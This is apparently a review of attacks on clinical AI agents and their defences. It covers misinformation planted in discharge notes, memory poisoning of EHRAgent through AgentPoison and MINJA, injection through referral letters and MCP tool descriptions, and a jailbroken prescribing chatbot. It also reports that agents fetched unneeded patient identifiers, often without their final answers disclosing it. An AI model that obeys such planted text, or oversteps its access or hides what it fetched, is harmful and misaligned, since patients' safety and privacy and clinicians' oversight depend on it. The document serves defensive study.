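A hospital can restrict who edits its policies, but its assistant also has to read notes from other clinics. In February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that measured how often models accept false claims in such notes. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the lead institution, describes the study's three sets of material: real discharge notes from the MIMIC database, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians.

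Two physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each discharge note, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Physicians also chose the 140 social media myths from more than 760 posts. The researchers gave each model a neutral prompt asking it to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, then repeated the test with ten prompts that each used a different logical fallacy.

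Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports 20 models and a similar number of prompts. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, also reports 20 models but more than 3.4 million queries. The prompt counts may be compatible. The study had 158,000 neutral prompts. Adding ten fallacy versions of each would make about 1.7 million prompts, and running every prompt twice would make about 3.5 million queries. Mount Sinai's nine may be families of models.

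HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports these rates across all the models:

| Material | Wording of the prompt | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources | Neutral | 31.7% |
| Discharge notes | Neutral | 46.1% |
| Social media | Neutral | 8.9% |
| All three sources | Claim said to be popular | 11.9% |

The overall rate of 31.7% depends heavily on the mix of material. If the rate for the clinical scenarios was about as low as the social media rate, discharge notes must have supplied roughly 60% of the prompts. The 46.1% figure is more relevant to a hospital.

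Most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept false claims or had no significant effect. The models were much less likely to accept a claim when the prompt said that many people believed it, perhaps because such phrases often introduce a myth that the writer goes on to correct. But they accepted more false claims when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed them or that ignoring them would have serious consequences.

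One of the study's leaders, Eyal Klang, concluded that for these models, what matters "is less whether a claim is correct than how it ...". The difference between discharge notes and Reddit posts doesn't show this, because the false claims were different too. Advice to drink cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus, or to avoid citrus before a blood test, sounds milder than the social media claim about rectal garlic. Reddit myths are also more likely to have well-known rebuttals in the training data. A fairer test would put the same false claim in a discharge note and a forum post. The increase when a senior clinician endorses the claim is better evidence for Klang's view, because the claim stayed the same.

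The models also differed widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model, accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. Dennstädt notes that some models trained specifically for medicine did worse than general ones. The medical model MediPhi accepted 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. The models named here date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

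The failures are more worrying because the neutral prompt told the models to look for false information. An assistant that summarises a note usually gets no such warning, so it might miss more errors. But its summary might also leave out the false recommendation. The 46.1% figure therefore measures how often a model fails to find an error, not how often an error reaches a patient.

#### False content and hidden instructions

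The model's mistake was to accept as true the note's advice that the patient drink milk. Neither that advice nor the other false recommendations contained instructions for the model. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model instead followed hidden instructions about which treatment to recommend. An attacker can combine the two methods, as Lee and colleagues did when they backed their instructions with invented guidelines.

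Malicious commands and false medical advice in documents need different defences. A developer can train a model to ignore commands in documents, but this wouldn't help with false advice, because an assistant that summarises a note is supposed to use what the note says. To find the error, someone has to compare the advice with a guideline, another record or their own medical knowledge. A fact-checker could miss a command to send a chart to an outside address, because the command need not contain a false claim.

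### How memory can lead an agent to the wrong patient

EHRAgent is a research system that answers questions about hospital records by writing and running database code. It stores each question with the reasoning and code that answered it. When a new question arrives, it retrieves the entries with the most similar questions and gives them to the language model as examples. The staff share one memory, so the solution to one doctor's question can help another doctor.

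Suppose an attacker has planted several records in an agent's memory in which the agent answered questions about patient 1041 by looking up patient 2093. When a doctor asks what drugs patient 1041 is taking, the search retrieves these records because they resemble the question. The model follows their example, writes code that runs without errors, and returns patient 2093's drugs as if they were patient 1041's. The list looks plausible, so the doctor may prescribe something that interacts with a drug missing from it. The agent has also disclosed part of another patient's record.

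#### AgentPoison

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked EHRAgent by planting records directly in its memory. The attacker needs write access to the memory and must also get a trigger into the victim's question. The researchers searched for trigger words that move a question's embedding away from those of ordinary questions and close to those of the planted records. Questions with the trigger then retrieve the planted records, while other questions still retrieve genuine ones. The search used a known embedding model, but the triggers often worked on other embedding models too.

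EHRAgent's memory starts with four records. Almost every attack the researchers tried succeeded against a memory that small, so they added 700 records from successful past tasks to make the test harder. They then planted two poisoned records. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, the agent retrieved only poisoned records for 98.9% of triggered questions, and it took the attacker's chosen action in 97.9% of those cases. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 72.9%, compared with 73.0% before the attack.

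The paper's best-known figures, an average attack success rate above 80% and a poison rate below 0.1%, do not describe the harm to EHRAgent. The 80% figure is for retrieval and is averaged over EHRAgent, a driving agent and a question-answering agent. EHRAgent's poison rate was nearly 0.3%, with two poisoned records among about 700.

The final measure, actual harm to the system, was 58.3% with GPT-3.5 and 65.6% with Llama 3, although Llama 3 took the attacker's action in only 21.5% of cases. These figures make sense if the final measure counts only cases in which the agent had already taken that action. If so, the whole attack succeeded about 56% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 14% with Llama 3.

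#### MINJA

A hospital can greatly reduce the risk of AgentPoison by restricting who can write to the memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker may not need that permission. In their attack, MINJA, an ordinary user asks the agent questions that contain a false reason for using another patient's data. The agent accepts the reason, answers on that basis and saves the exchange to its own memory. The attacker gradually removes the false reason from later questions, so the stored questions come to resemble a doctor's. The victim's question needs no trigger beyond the patient's number or the drug's name.

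The researchers used GPT-4 and two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. On MIMIC-III they tried to swap one patient for another, and on eICU one drug for another. They tested nine pairs on each database, with 15 attack questions per pair mixed among 50 questions from other users. They then asked 30 new questions about each victim.

The agent produced the wrong patient's reasoning in 57.0% of the MIMIC-III tests and the wrong drug's in 90.0% of the eICU tests. Its average accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed. (The paper's overall success rate of 76.8% also covers online shopping and general knowledge, so it's a poor estimate for a health record.)

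Planting the records was easier than getting them to change the agent's answers. The agent stored the attacker's reasoning for 95.6% of the attack questions on MIMIC-III and 98.5% on eICU. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures the two steps separately, but it uses "attack success rate" for writing the record and a second rate for the record's later influence, so a high attack success rate in that paper doesn't mean the planted records changed many answers.

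Commercial assistants can also store planted memories. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 trials. In a separate test of the whole attack, planted memories changed the models' behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases when the later question was closely related to the attacker's goal, and in at most 1.0% otherwise. A false record about one patient would therefore probably have little effect on answers about unrelated patients.

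### How legitimate records weaken the attack

An agent's memory in real use would contain far more genuine questions than Dong and colleagues' main test did. When they increased the number of questions from other users from 25 to 100, attack success on three pairs of patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The drug attack's success fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from one patient to the next, so genuine records about other patients can be retrieved instead of the planted ones.

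*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) tested this protection more directly. The attacker was again an ordinary user of an agent with shared memory. The tests used one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate records, four of them general health questions and two about the victim. The table gives the share of tests in which the agent used the wrong patient's data.

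| Memory before the attack | Attack questions | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | Up to 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six legitimate records | 2 | Up to 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 4 | Up to 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six legitimate records | 4 | Up to 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

The legitimate records seem to have protected the two models in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, they kept most of the planted records out of the model's input. With Llama, the planted records nearly always got in, but the model followed the correct examples beside them. Retrieving more records weakened this protection because it let in planted records that would otherwise have ranked too low.

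Sunil and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital, where the agent's memory might hold millions of records. Their attacker asked only two to four questions. Dong and colleagues' attacker asked 15 and succeeded 31.1% of the time against 100 legitimate questions. Also, however large the memory was, it would hold no earlier questions about a newly admitted patient, so the planted questions would compete only with questions about other patients.

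The exact percentages also call for some caution. The agent ranked records by edit distance, which counts the characters that differ between two questions, so an agent that uses embeddings might retrieve different records. The unrounded figure for GPT-4o-mini, 6.67%, can't be a share of exactly 50 runs, so it must be based on a different number of runs. The fall from 62% is still too large to be a result of how the runs were counted.

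### The cost of filtering

Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen users' questions before the agent stored anything. Prompted to look for claims that one patient's or drug's data belonged to another, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III and 130 of 135 on eICU. With the same prompt, it caught none of the 135 in the shopping test, where the attack took a different form. A hospital that uses such a filter must therefore correctly anticipate the form of the attack.

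A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 123 and 121 of the attack questions, but it also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate questions on MIMIC-III and 3 of 50 on eICU. At the MIMIC-III rate, a hospital whose staff ask 1,000 legitimate questions a day would get 680 false alarms.

Sunil and colleagues built a more elaborate filter. It gave each record a trust score from 0 to 1, based on checks of the code and the answer, and lowered the score as the record aged. The agent stored only records with high scores. They tested the filter with 101 attack questions. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 records that reached it, including legitimate ones, which kept the memory safe but left it empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records and gave each a perfect score. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned. A second check at retrieval would have removed none of them, because it relied on the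 same scores.

The same model acted as both agent and guard in each test, which may explain why the guard accepted reasoning that the agent had also accepted. The filter computed part of its score by comparing the agent's answer with the dataset's correct answer, which a hospital wouldn't have.

*MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) reported an attack that worked against agent memories containing thousands of records. The auditor tested in the paper checked records one at a time and largely failed to flag the attack.

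Sunil and colleagues suggest using a trusted database to check any claim that one patient's data has moved to another. For the patient swap, ordinary software could do a simpler check by comparing the patient number in the doctor's question with the number in the agent's database query and stopping the query if they differ. This doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording, but it would miss a swapped drug and would need exceptions for questions that involve several patients.

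A hospital could also give each user a separate memory, though the agent would then lose what it learned from other people's questions. Separate memories would stop attackers who have only their own login, a much larger group than those who can take over someone else's account. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over the victim's account, but someone with a doctor's login can already read patients' charts.

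### When a poisoned note becomes training data

The same note can be used in both kinds of attack. Suppose an attacker adds a false maximum dose to a clinic letter so that a discharge assistant will repeat it. While the assistant only retrieves the letter, the hospital can end the attack by deleting it. If the hospital later fine-tunes a model on its exported letters, the letter becomes poisoned training data, even if the attacker did not expect this. Deleting it from the chart would then not change the new model.

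Training on one false letter among 65,000 would probably have little effect on the model, especially if the others give the correct dose. But the assistant may have repeated the false dose in hundreds of discharge summaries before anyone noticed, and the export would include those too. An attack that needed only one document while the assistant was in use could therefore produce the many examples usually needed to poison a model through training.

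Agent memory makes this easier because its records are already pairs of questions and worked answers, the form developers use for fine-tuning. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes an attack in which planted text misleads a "teacher" agent while developers record its work. A "student" model trained on those recordings then learns the behaviour, even though the attacker never touches its training set directly. A hospital that plans to train on its agent's past work would need to remove the poisoned records, and any later records in which the agent followed them, before exporting the data.

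## Attacks on clinical agents that call tools

When an assistant only writes a summary, the doctor has a chance to notice a false dose in it before anything happens. An agent that calls tools can put that dose straight into a draft order, and it can open a chart or send a message before the doctor sees anything.

### From a referral letter to a message

Suppose a GP refers a patient with an irregular heartbeat to a hospital heart clinic. A cardiologist asks the clinic's agent to read the referral letter, look up the patient's chart, draft an order for a blood thinner, and message the GP with the plan.

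The software around the model first assembles the model's input from the system prompt, a description of each available tool, and the cardiologist's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies details such as a patient number. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the input, and sends the whole input back to the model. This loop, described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), repeats until the model treats the task as complete. The model has no direct access to the patient record because it only writes requests, which the software can refuse.

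The agents in *PhysicianBench* (2026), a research test built on realistic health records, have tools that look up diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and notes. Other tools create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. With similar tools, the cardiologist's task would expose the agent to hostile content at these points:

| Step | Text that enters the model's input | Who could have tampered with it | What the tool call could do if the attack works |
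|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Tool descriptions | Whoever runs a connected tool | Nothing yet, but the text can affect every later step |
| Read the letter | The letter and its attachments | Someone at the GP's practice, or anyone who can forge or alter a letter | Nothing yet, but the text can affect every later step |
| Look up the chart | Notes, results and portal messages | The patient, other staff, or another clinic's system | Open the wrong chart, or more of it than the task needs |
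| Draft the order | The ordering system's reply | Whoever runs that system | Put the wrong drug, dose or patient in the queue for signature |
| Send the message | The messaging system's reply | Whoever runs that system | Disclose part of the record to an outsider |

Because the software resends the whole input at each step, a sentence in the letter can change the message three steps later. The clinic can't take back a message that has left the hospital, though it can still delete a bad draft order.

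### Four causes of the same harm

Suppose the task ends with the patient's chart in a stranger's inbox.

The cause may be an injected instruction, such as a line in the letter with a command to send a copy of the chart to a certain address. The agent then does something the cardiologist did not ask for.

When an attacker injects a false fact or identifier, the agent does what the cardiologist asked but uses the wrong data. If the letter gives the attacker's address as the GP's, the agent may send its message there. Similarly, a false kidney test result could lead to the wrong dose, and a false patient number could lead to an order for the wrong patient.

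A malicious tool can leak the chart even if the letter is genuine. Its description might contain an instruction to attach the full chart to every message, or its code might secretly copy each message to the tool's operator. An honest mistake in a description can also cause harm, for example if a tool described as saving a draft actually sends it.

The agent may also have wider permissions than the task needs. Even without an attacker, it might attach the whole chart when the GP needed only the plan. Wide permissions also increase the damage from the other three causes, since an injected instruction can expose only the charts that the agent can open.

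Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, checking the GP's address would not stop a messaging tool that copies everything to its operator.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, so each prediction depends on all of it:

p(next token | system prompt ∥ tool descriptions ∥ request ∥ letter),

where ∥ means that the software joins the texts end to end. The software can put labels around the letter to mark it as data, but the labels are also tokens. Training can teach a model that text between such labels rarely contains commands it should follow. That makes the model less likely to obey a command there, but it doesn't make obeying impossible.

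Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database its command and its data separately, but language models have no such separate channel. In Choi and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, I stands for the instructions, D for the data and A for the attacker's text. An injected instruction works when

LLM(I, D ∥ A) ≈ LLM(I ∥ A, D),

which means that the model behaves as if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions.

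The same weakness lets an attacker pass off false data as trustworthy. When a patient sends a portal message, the patient writes the body and the hospital's software fills in the sender's name. The patient could write a body that looks like the end of one message and the start of another from a doctor. Ordinary software would treat all of it as the patient's text, but Choi and colleagues found that language models often don't, even when the text only roughly imitates the message format. Across six models, this kind of attack succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on data in JSON, a common format for structured records, and 33.3% to 100% of the time on web page data.

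Defences built to stop injected instructions did little against injected data. In tests of defended agents, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while injected data succeeded up to 50% of the time. These were general-purpose agents, so the rates may differ for agents that work in health records.

A 0.7% success rate still matters if the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who sent 100 letters, each with an independent 0.7% chance of success, would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

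Referral letters are also difficult because they contain genuine instructions. A GP may ask the clinic to start a blood thinner and repeat the blood tests in two weeks, and the agent is supposed to help with that. A model that could identify every instruction would still have to work out which ones the letter's author had the authority to give. It can't do this from the text alone, because an attacker can claim to be anyone.

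### Teams of agents that read the same record

Several models that check each other's work might be harder to mislead than one model. Researchers have built medical systems on this principle, in which agents act as different specialists, discuss a case and reach a joint decision. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tests whether such teams resist planted text.

The researchers used 591 MedQA exam questions and added a passage to the end of each patient's record that argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer. They tested eight versions of the attack. Two gave the model an instruction, and the other six used persuasion, such as an invented study or a note about what specialists had agreed. An attack counted as successful if the system answered the question correctly without the passage but gave the attacker's answer with it.

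With Qwen3.8-27B as the underlying model, the attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time against MDAgents and 28.7% of the time against a single model. With Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). Against a second system, MedAgents, they succeeded 21.7% of the time with Qwen. MDAgents gives some cases to a single agent and others to a team, depending on their complexity, so its results don't come only from group discussions.

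A majority vote reduces errors when the agents make different mistakes. If each of five agents has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 16% of the time. If the same passage misleads all five together, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time, as often as a single agent. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack. With the planted passage, this happened in almost two-thirds of the records, and the wrong answer was almost always the attacker's.

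Sakib and colleagues attribute this to every agent reading the same planted text. The agents in each test also ran on the same model, which probably made them susceptible to the same arguments. A team of different models might disagree more often, but the experiment didn't include one.

Teams of agents can cope better with a malicious member than with a tampered chart. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) replaced one of five agents with a malicious one. Decentralised teams resisted it better than teams whose members all contributed to a shared pool of information. The other agents still had clean information of their own, whereas a tampered chart deprives every agent of it.

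### Checking judgments against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues found that a model often followed a planted passage that it rejected when asked about it separately. In 84% to 89% of successful attacks, the same model answered no when asked whether the patient's findings supported the passage.

They built a defence on this observation. After the system has reached a decision, a small model sorts each sentence of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, or judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A second step checks whether any of the judgments support the system's decision. If so, a third step compares each judgment with the findings and with medical knowledge, without access to the decision. The software then deletes the unsupported judgments and the system decides again.

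In one example, MDAgents correctly recommended the antiviral drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV. A planted note that claimed expert support changed the recommendation to reassurance and follow-up. The check showed that the baby's findings did not support the note, and without the note the system recommended zidovudine again.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over all eight. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injected text, was the best of the existing defences tested.

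| System | No defence | PromptArmor | Check against findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Accuracy on questions without an attack changed by less than half a percentage point. The older defences mostly screen for commands, so they tend to miss a note that reads like a colleague's opinion. The check applies the same test to every judgment in the record, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack.

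The figures of 4% to 7% apply to multiple-choice questions and an attacker who gets one attempt, and results were weaker under harder conditions. An attacker who rewrote the passage up to five times after seeing the system's answers succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases despite the defence, compared with 54% to 84% without it. In a different test, which used free-text recommendations, the defence reduced the rate of harmful answers by MDAgents with Qwen from 26.5% to 14.1%.

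The check also removes some good advice. Adding a true note that supported the right answer raised accuracy for MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but with the check it was 93%. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the check lowered it to 52%. The check can confirm only information the model already contains, so it tends to delete a specialist's advice when that advice would help most.

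The defence assumes the findings are true, so a false kidney result would pass through it and could make bad advice look well supported. The study also measured changed answers and gave the agents no tools. An instruction to send the chart elsewhere might not support any diagnosis, and the second step would then ignore it. Because the check starts only after the system has decided, an agent could already have sent the message. To protect an agent, a hospital would have to run a similar check before each important tool call, and nobody has shown that it would work as well there.

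### Malicious and misdescribed tools

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server sends the agent each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it requires. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use. As *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out, the model treats these descriptions as trusted context, so whoever writes one can influence what the agent does.

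*MCP-DPT* (2026) lists several versions of the attack. A tool's description may contain hidden instructions or promote the tool so strongly that the model selects it over safer ones. A malicious tool may imitate the name of a trusted one. It may also work normally until the hospital approves it, then change in an automatic update.

An attacker can put instructions in one tool's description that lead an agent to misuse another tool. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) gives the example of a tool that appears to look up details of medical articles. Its description leads the agent to use a different tool to open a file of personal information, then write a phone number from it to a location the attacker chose. The agent might never need to call the article tool, because the agent's input includes the description from the start.

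*MCPTox* (2025) tested this kind of attack with tools from 45 real MCP servers and found that it succeeded over 72% of the time against the most vulnerable agent. The tests did not concern health records. They matter to hospitals mainly because vendors have begun to connect their agents to other companies' applications, as Epic did in October 2026.

A hospital can pin tools as it pins software packages, by approving each tool's description and code and blocking any version that differs. This won't help if the tool runs on someone else's server and only its hidden code changes.

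### Permissions wider than the task needs

Agents sometimes use access they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) tested 11 agents on 544 scenarios, and 6 of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) studied the medical version of this problem in *Accessed, never disclosed*. Across 374,000 trials with synthetic patients, they gave five models clinical tasks and a tool that returned patients' names and other identifiers. Some of the tasks didn't need this information. The identifiers contained unique marker strings, so the researchers could tell both whether the agent had fetched them and whether they appeared in its answer.

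Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers for a task that didn't need them, and GPT-5.5 did so only under the two weakest of four privacy policies. The other three models fetched unneeded identifiers in 11.3% to 38.3% of trials overall, and in 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest policy. In roughly half to nine-tenths of the calls under that policy, the final answer did not reveal that the agent had fetched identifiers.

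Under the three stricter policies, the three weaker models fetched unnecessary identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the user asked only for the clinical task, but in 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed that the workflow had approval. The researchers did not test whether the same claim would work if an attacker planted it in a letter.

#### What least privilege means for an agent

The principle of least privilege is that a person or program should have only the access it needs for its job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to agents at five levels: which tools they can see, when they can use each one, what details they can supply, what data they get back, and what authority they can pass to other agents.

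For the referral task, the software might offer only the four tools needed and make the ordering tool available after the chart lookup. It could lock the patient number and take the GP's address from the hospital's own directory. The chart tool could return kidney results and current drugs but leave out psychiatric notes. An injected instruction could then misuse few tools and expose little patient data, and the false address in the letter would have no effect.

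*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that software can set permissions separately for each task, because the agent receives the task as text. An attacker who manipulates the model can't make it misuse a credential it never received. But the software still has to interpret the task correctly, and an attacker could manipulate a request to seek too much access.

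Reviewing permissions one by one can also miss the harmful combinations that Chu describes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. In a hospital, an agent that reads messages from strangers and an agent that sends charts may each look safe alone but become unsafe when they pass work to each other.

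#### Testing a more restricted agent

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, measured how much a more restricted design helped in an agent that wrote medical reports from synthetic patient records and real chest X-rays. Some reports included a diagnosis for possible Covid-19. In the original version, a single agent had all the data and tools. The new version divided the work among several agents, gave each a list of permitted tools, and assembled the prompts on the server, where users couldn't alter them. Kearns chose these controls using AI TRiSM, the research firm Gartner's framework for trust, risk and security management.

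He ran 500 attacks across five small commercial models. The redesign reduced the success of attacks through retrieved records from 31% to 10%, and of attacks through free-text fields in the patient's record from 42% to 25%. The effect depended heavily on what the attacker wanted:

| Attacker's goal | Attacks on each version | Success, original | Success, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through retrieved records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
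| Change the diagnosis through free-text fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make the agent use a tool improperly | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other content | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

Seven tool attacks worked against the original version. In six of them, the new version's model still tried to make the injected call, but the software blocked it because the tool wasn't on the agent's list of allowed tools. This is good evidence for putting restrictions outside the model.

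Restrictions did almost nothing to stop a false note in the patient's record from changing the diagnosis. Writing a diagnosis is the agent's job, so the attack needed no extra permission. Of the 35 attacks that still worked against the new version, 32 changed the Covid-19 result. Kearns suggests, but has not tested, having ordinary software copy values such as the X-ray model's result directly into the report and then flag any disagreement with the text.

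The original version was unusually weak. It put all users in one conversation, so an attacker could retrieve another patient's report, and it let users alter the prompts before they reached the server. A hospital whose software lacks these flaws would probably gain less from a redesign. Kearns also sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results and scored them by himself. He did not test an attacker who adapts to the defences or runs a malicious tool server, and his restrictions would not detect a permitted tool that had changed its behaviour.

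#### The cost of blocking a call

Restrictions that block necessary tool calls may also harm patients. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that made no unnecessary lookups in the identifier study, also skipped 15.4% of the necessary ones under one of the stricter policies.

Lee, Banerjee and Lee then tried a gate, a separate check that decides whether each proposed call is necessary before the software runs it. They applied it to calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. As its own gate, DeepSeek allowed 12 of 1,356 unnecessary calls and blocked 48 of 3,832 necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed none of the unnecessary calls and blocked 22 of the necessary ones. A rule based on the type of task made no errors, but it used the same labels that the researchers had used to define which calls were necessary. In a hospital, someone would first have to write those labels, and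 many requests would not fit into one type of task.

### Isolation and logs

Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a four-layer design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The first layer runs each agent in a sandbox, so that a malicious command can't spread to other machines. The second keeps passwords and access keys in a separate program that makes requests on the agent's behalf. The third lets the agent connect only to approved addresses. The fourth labels outside text as untrusted and gives the model rules for handling it. Maiti considers this layer the most fragile because it depends on the model obeying the rules.

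Maiti reports an audit but no test of these layers under attack, and gives no attack success rates. In March 2026 an automated auditor found four serious problems, including 12 access keys in one agent's start-up file and files of credentials that any program on the machine could read. The company fixed all four the same day. The abstract describes an architecture already in production, but the body of the paper calls the complete version a "migration target".

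Maiti also claims in the abstract to cover all eleven cases from an earlier study of agent failures, but in the body claims direct protection against nine. One of the nine seems to be a case in which agents helped each other usefully and needed no protection. For the other eight, Maiti matched each attack with a defence on paper but did not rerun the attack. The audit shows that basic security mistakes occur around healthcare agents and that scanning can find them, but not how often the four layers would stop an attack.

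The layers also protect against theft better than against misuse. An agent that can't see a password can still use the separate program to make a permitted request. A list of approved addresses would stop a chart from going to an unknown website, but an agent using the hospital's own email system could still email the wrong person.

CaMeL, a general design that Kearns discusses, fixes the agent's sequence of steps using only the user's request, so text that the agent reads later can't add a step. This would prevent a letter from making the agent send an extra message. But if the plan is to order the drug that the letter recommends, the letter's contents still determine which drug the agent orders.

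Logs can't stop the first harmful action, but they can help a hospital find it and identify the cause. To do this, they need to record the tool call, its details, the task it was for, and the text the model had read beforehand. In Kearns' experiment, the redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked before, but his logs were incomplete. They linked six of the stopped attacks to the list of permitted tools and at most six to a filter that screened incoming text. Another control kept no record of its decisions, so he could not tell what had stopped the other 31.

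### What a clinician can see before approving

Vendors often respond to these concerns by saying that a clinician approves the agent's work, which does prevent some harm. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to realise that something is missing.

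A clinician approving an agent's action can't catch an error they have no way to see, such as an earlier lookup in the wrong chart. Ghafouri (2026) tested this problem in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* with language models as reviewers. She copied correct records of an agent's work and put one error in each copy, such as a skipped laboratory check or a dose ten times too high.

When the reviewers saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct records. If the error had not changed the answer, they flagged the faulty copies no more often than the correct ones. When they also saw the tool calls, they flagged the faulty copies 46 percentage points more often than the correct ones, and 81 points more often when they saw the health record's responses as well. The reviewers were not clinicians, so these figures don't show how well a doctor would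 do. But a doctor, like a model, could not tell a faulty record from a correct one if both looked the same on screen.

People also miss visible errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were always right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real system would probably make mistakes less often, and its users might be even less alert to them.

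Similar results come from other kinds of diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The same review notes that explanations don't reliably solve the problem and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. This is a concern with planted text because an agent may repeat the attacker's invented evidence as its explanation.

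Studies of clinicians at work are more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots almost always edited AI-drafted replies before sending them.

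Neither finding shows that clinicians would catch an attack. Nobody planted false advice in the trial, and a doctor can shorten a reply without checking the dose in it. Approval works best when the error is on the screen and the clinician can quickly compare it with a source. For the referral task, the approval screen could show the patient's name and date of birth, the recipient's address, the kidney result with its date, and whether each item came from the letter or the hospital's own records. If the cardiologist also had to approve every chart lookup, there would probably be so many requests that they would approve them out of habit, so automatic restrictions suit lookups better.

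### Published tests of deployed systems

The published example closest to an attack on a deployed clinical agent involves Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through a chatbot. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which Utah allows the company's AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs and physicians review the first 250 patients. In March 2026 the security firm Mindgard published a test in which it got Doctronic's public chatbot to spread false vaccine claims, among other things (Axios, *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, 2026).

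Most of the changes lasted only for one conversation. But according to SC Media, the testers also got the chatbot to write a tripled dose of the opioid OxyContin into a clinical note that could go to a human clinician for approval. If the clinician approved the note, the tripled dose could be prescribed.

The test covered only the public chatbot, not the version in Utah's pilot. The pilot version excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin, and Doctronic and the state say it has further safeguards. The testers also acted as a dishonest user, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone planted text in an honest patient's chart. MedCity News (2026) notes that Mindgard sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, which gives it an interest in dramatic results.

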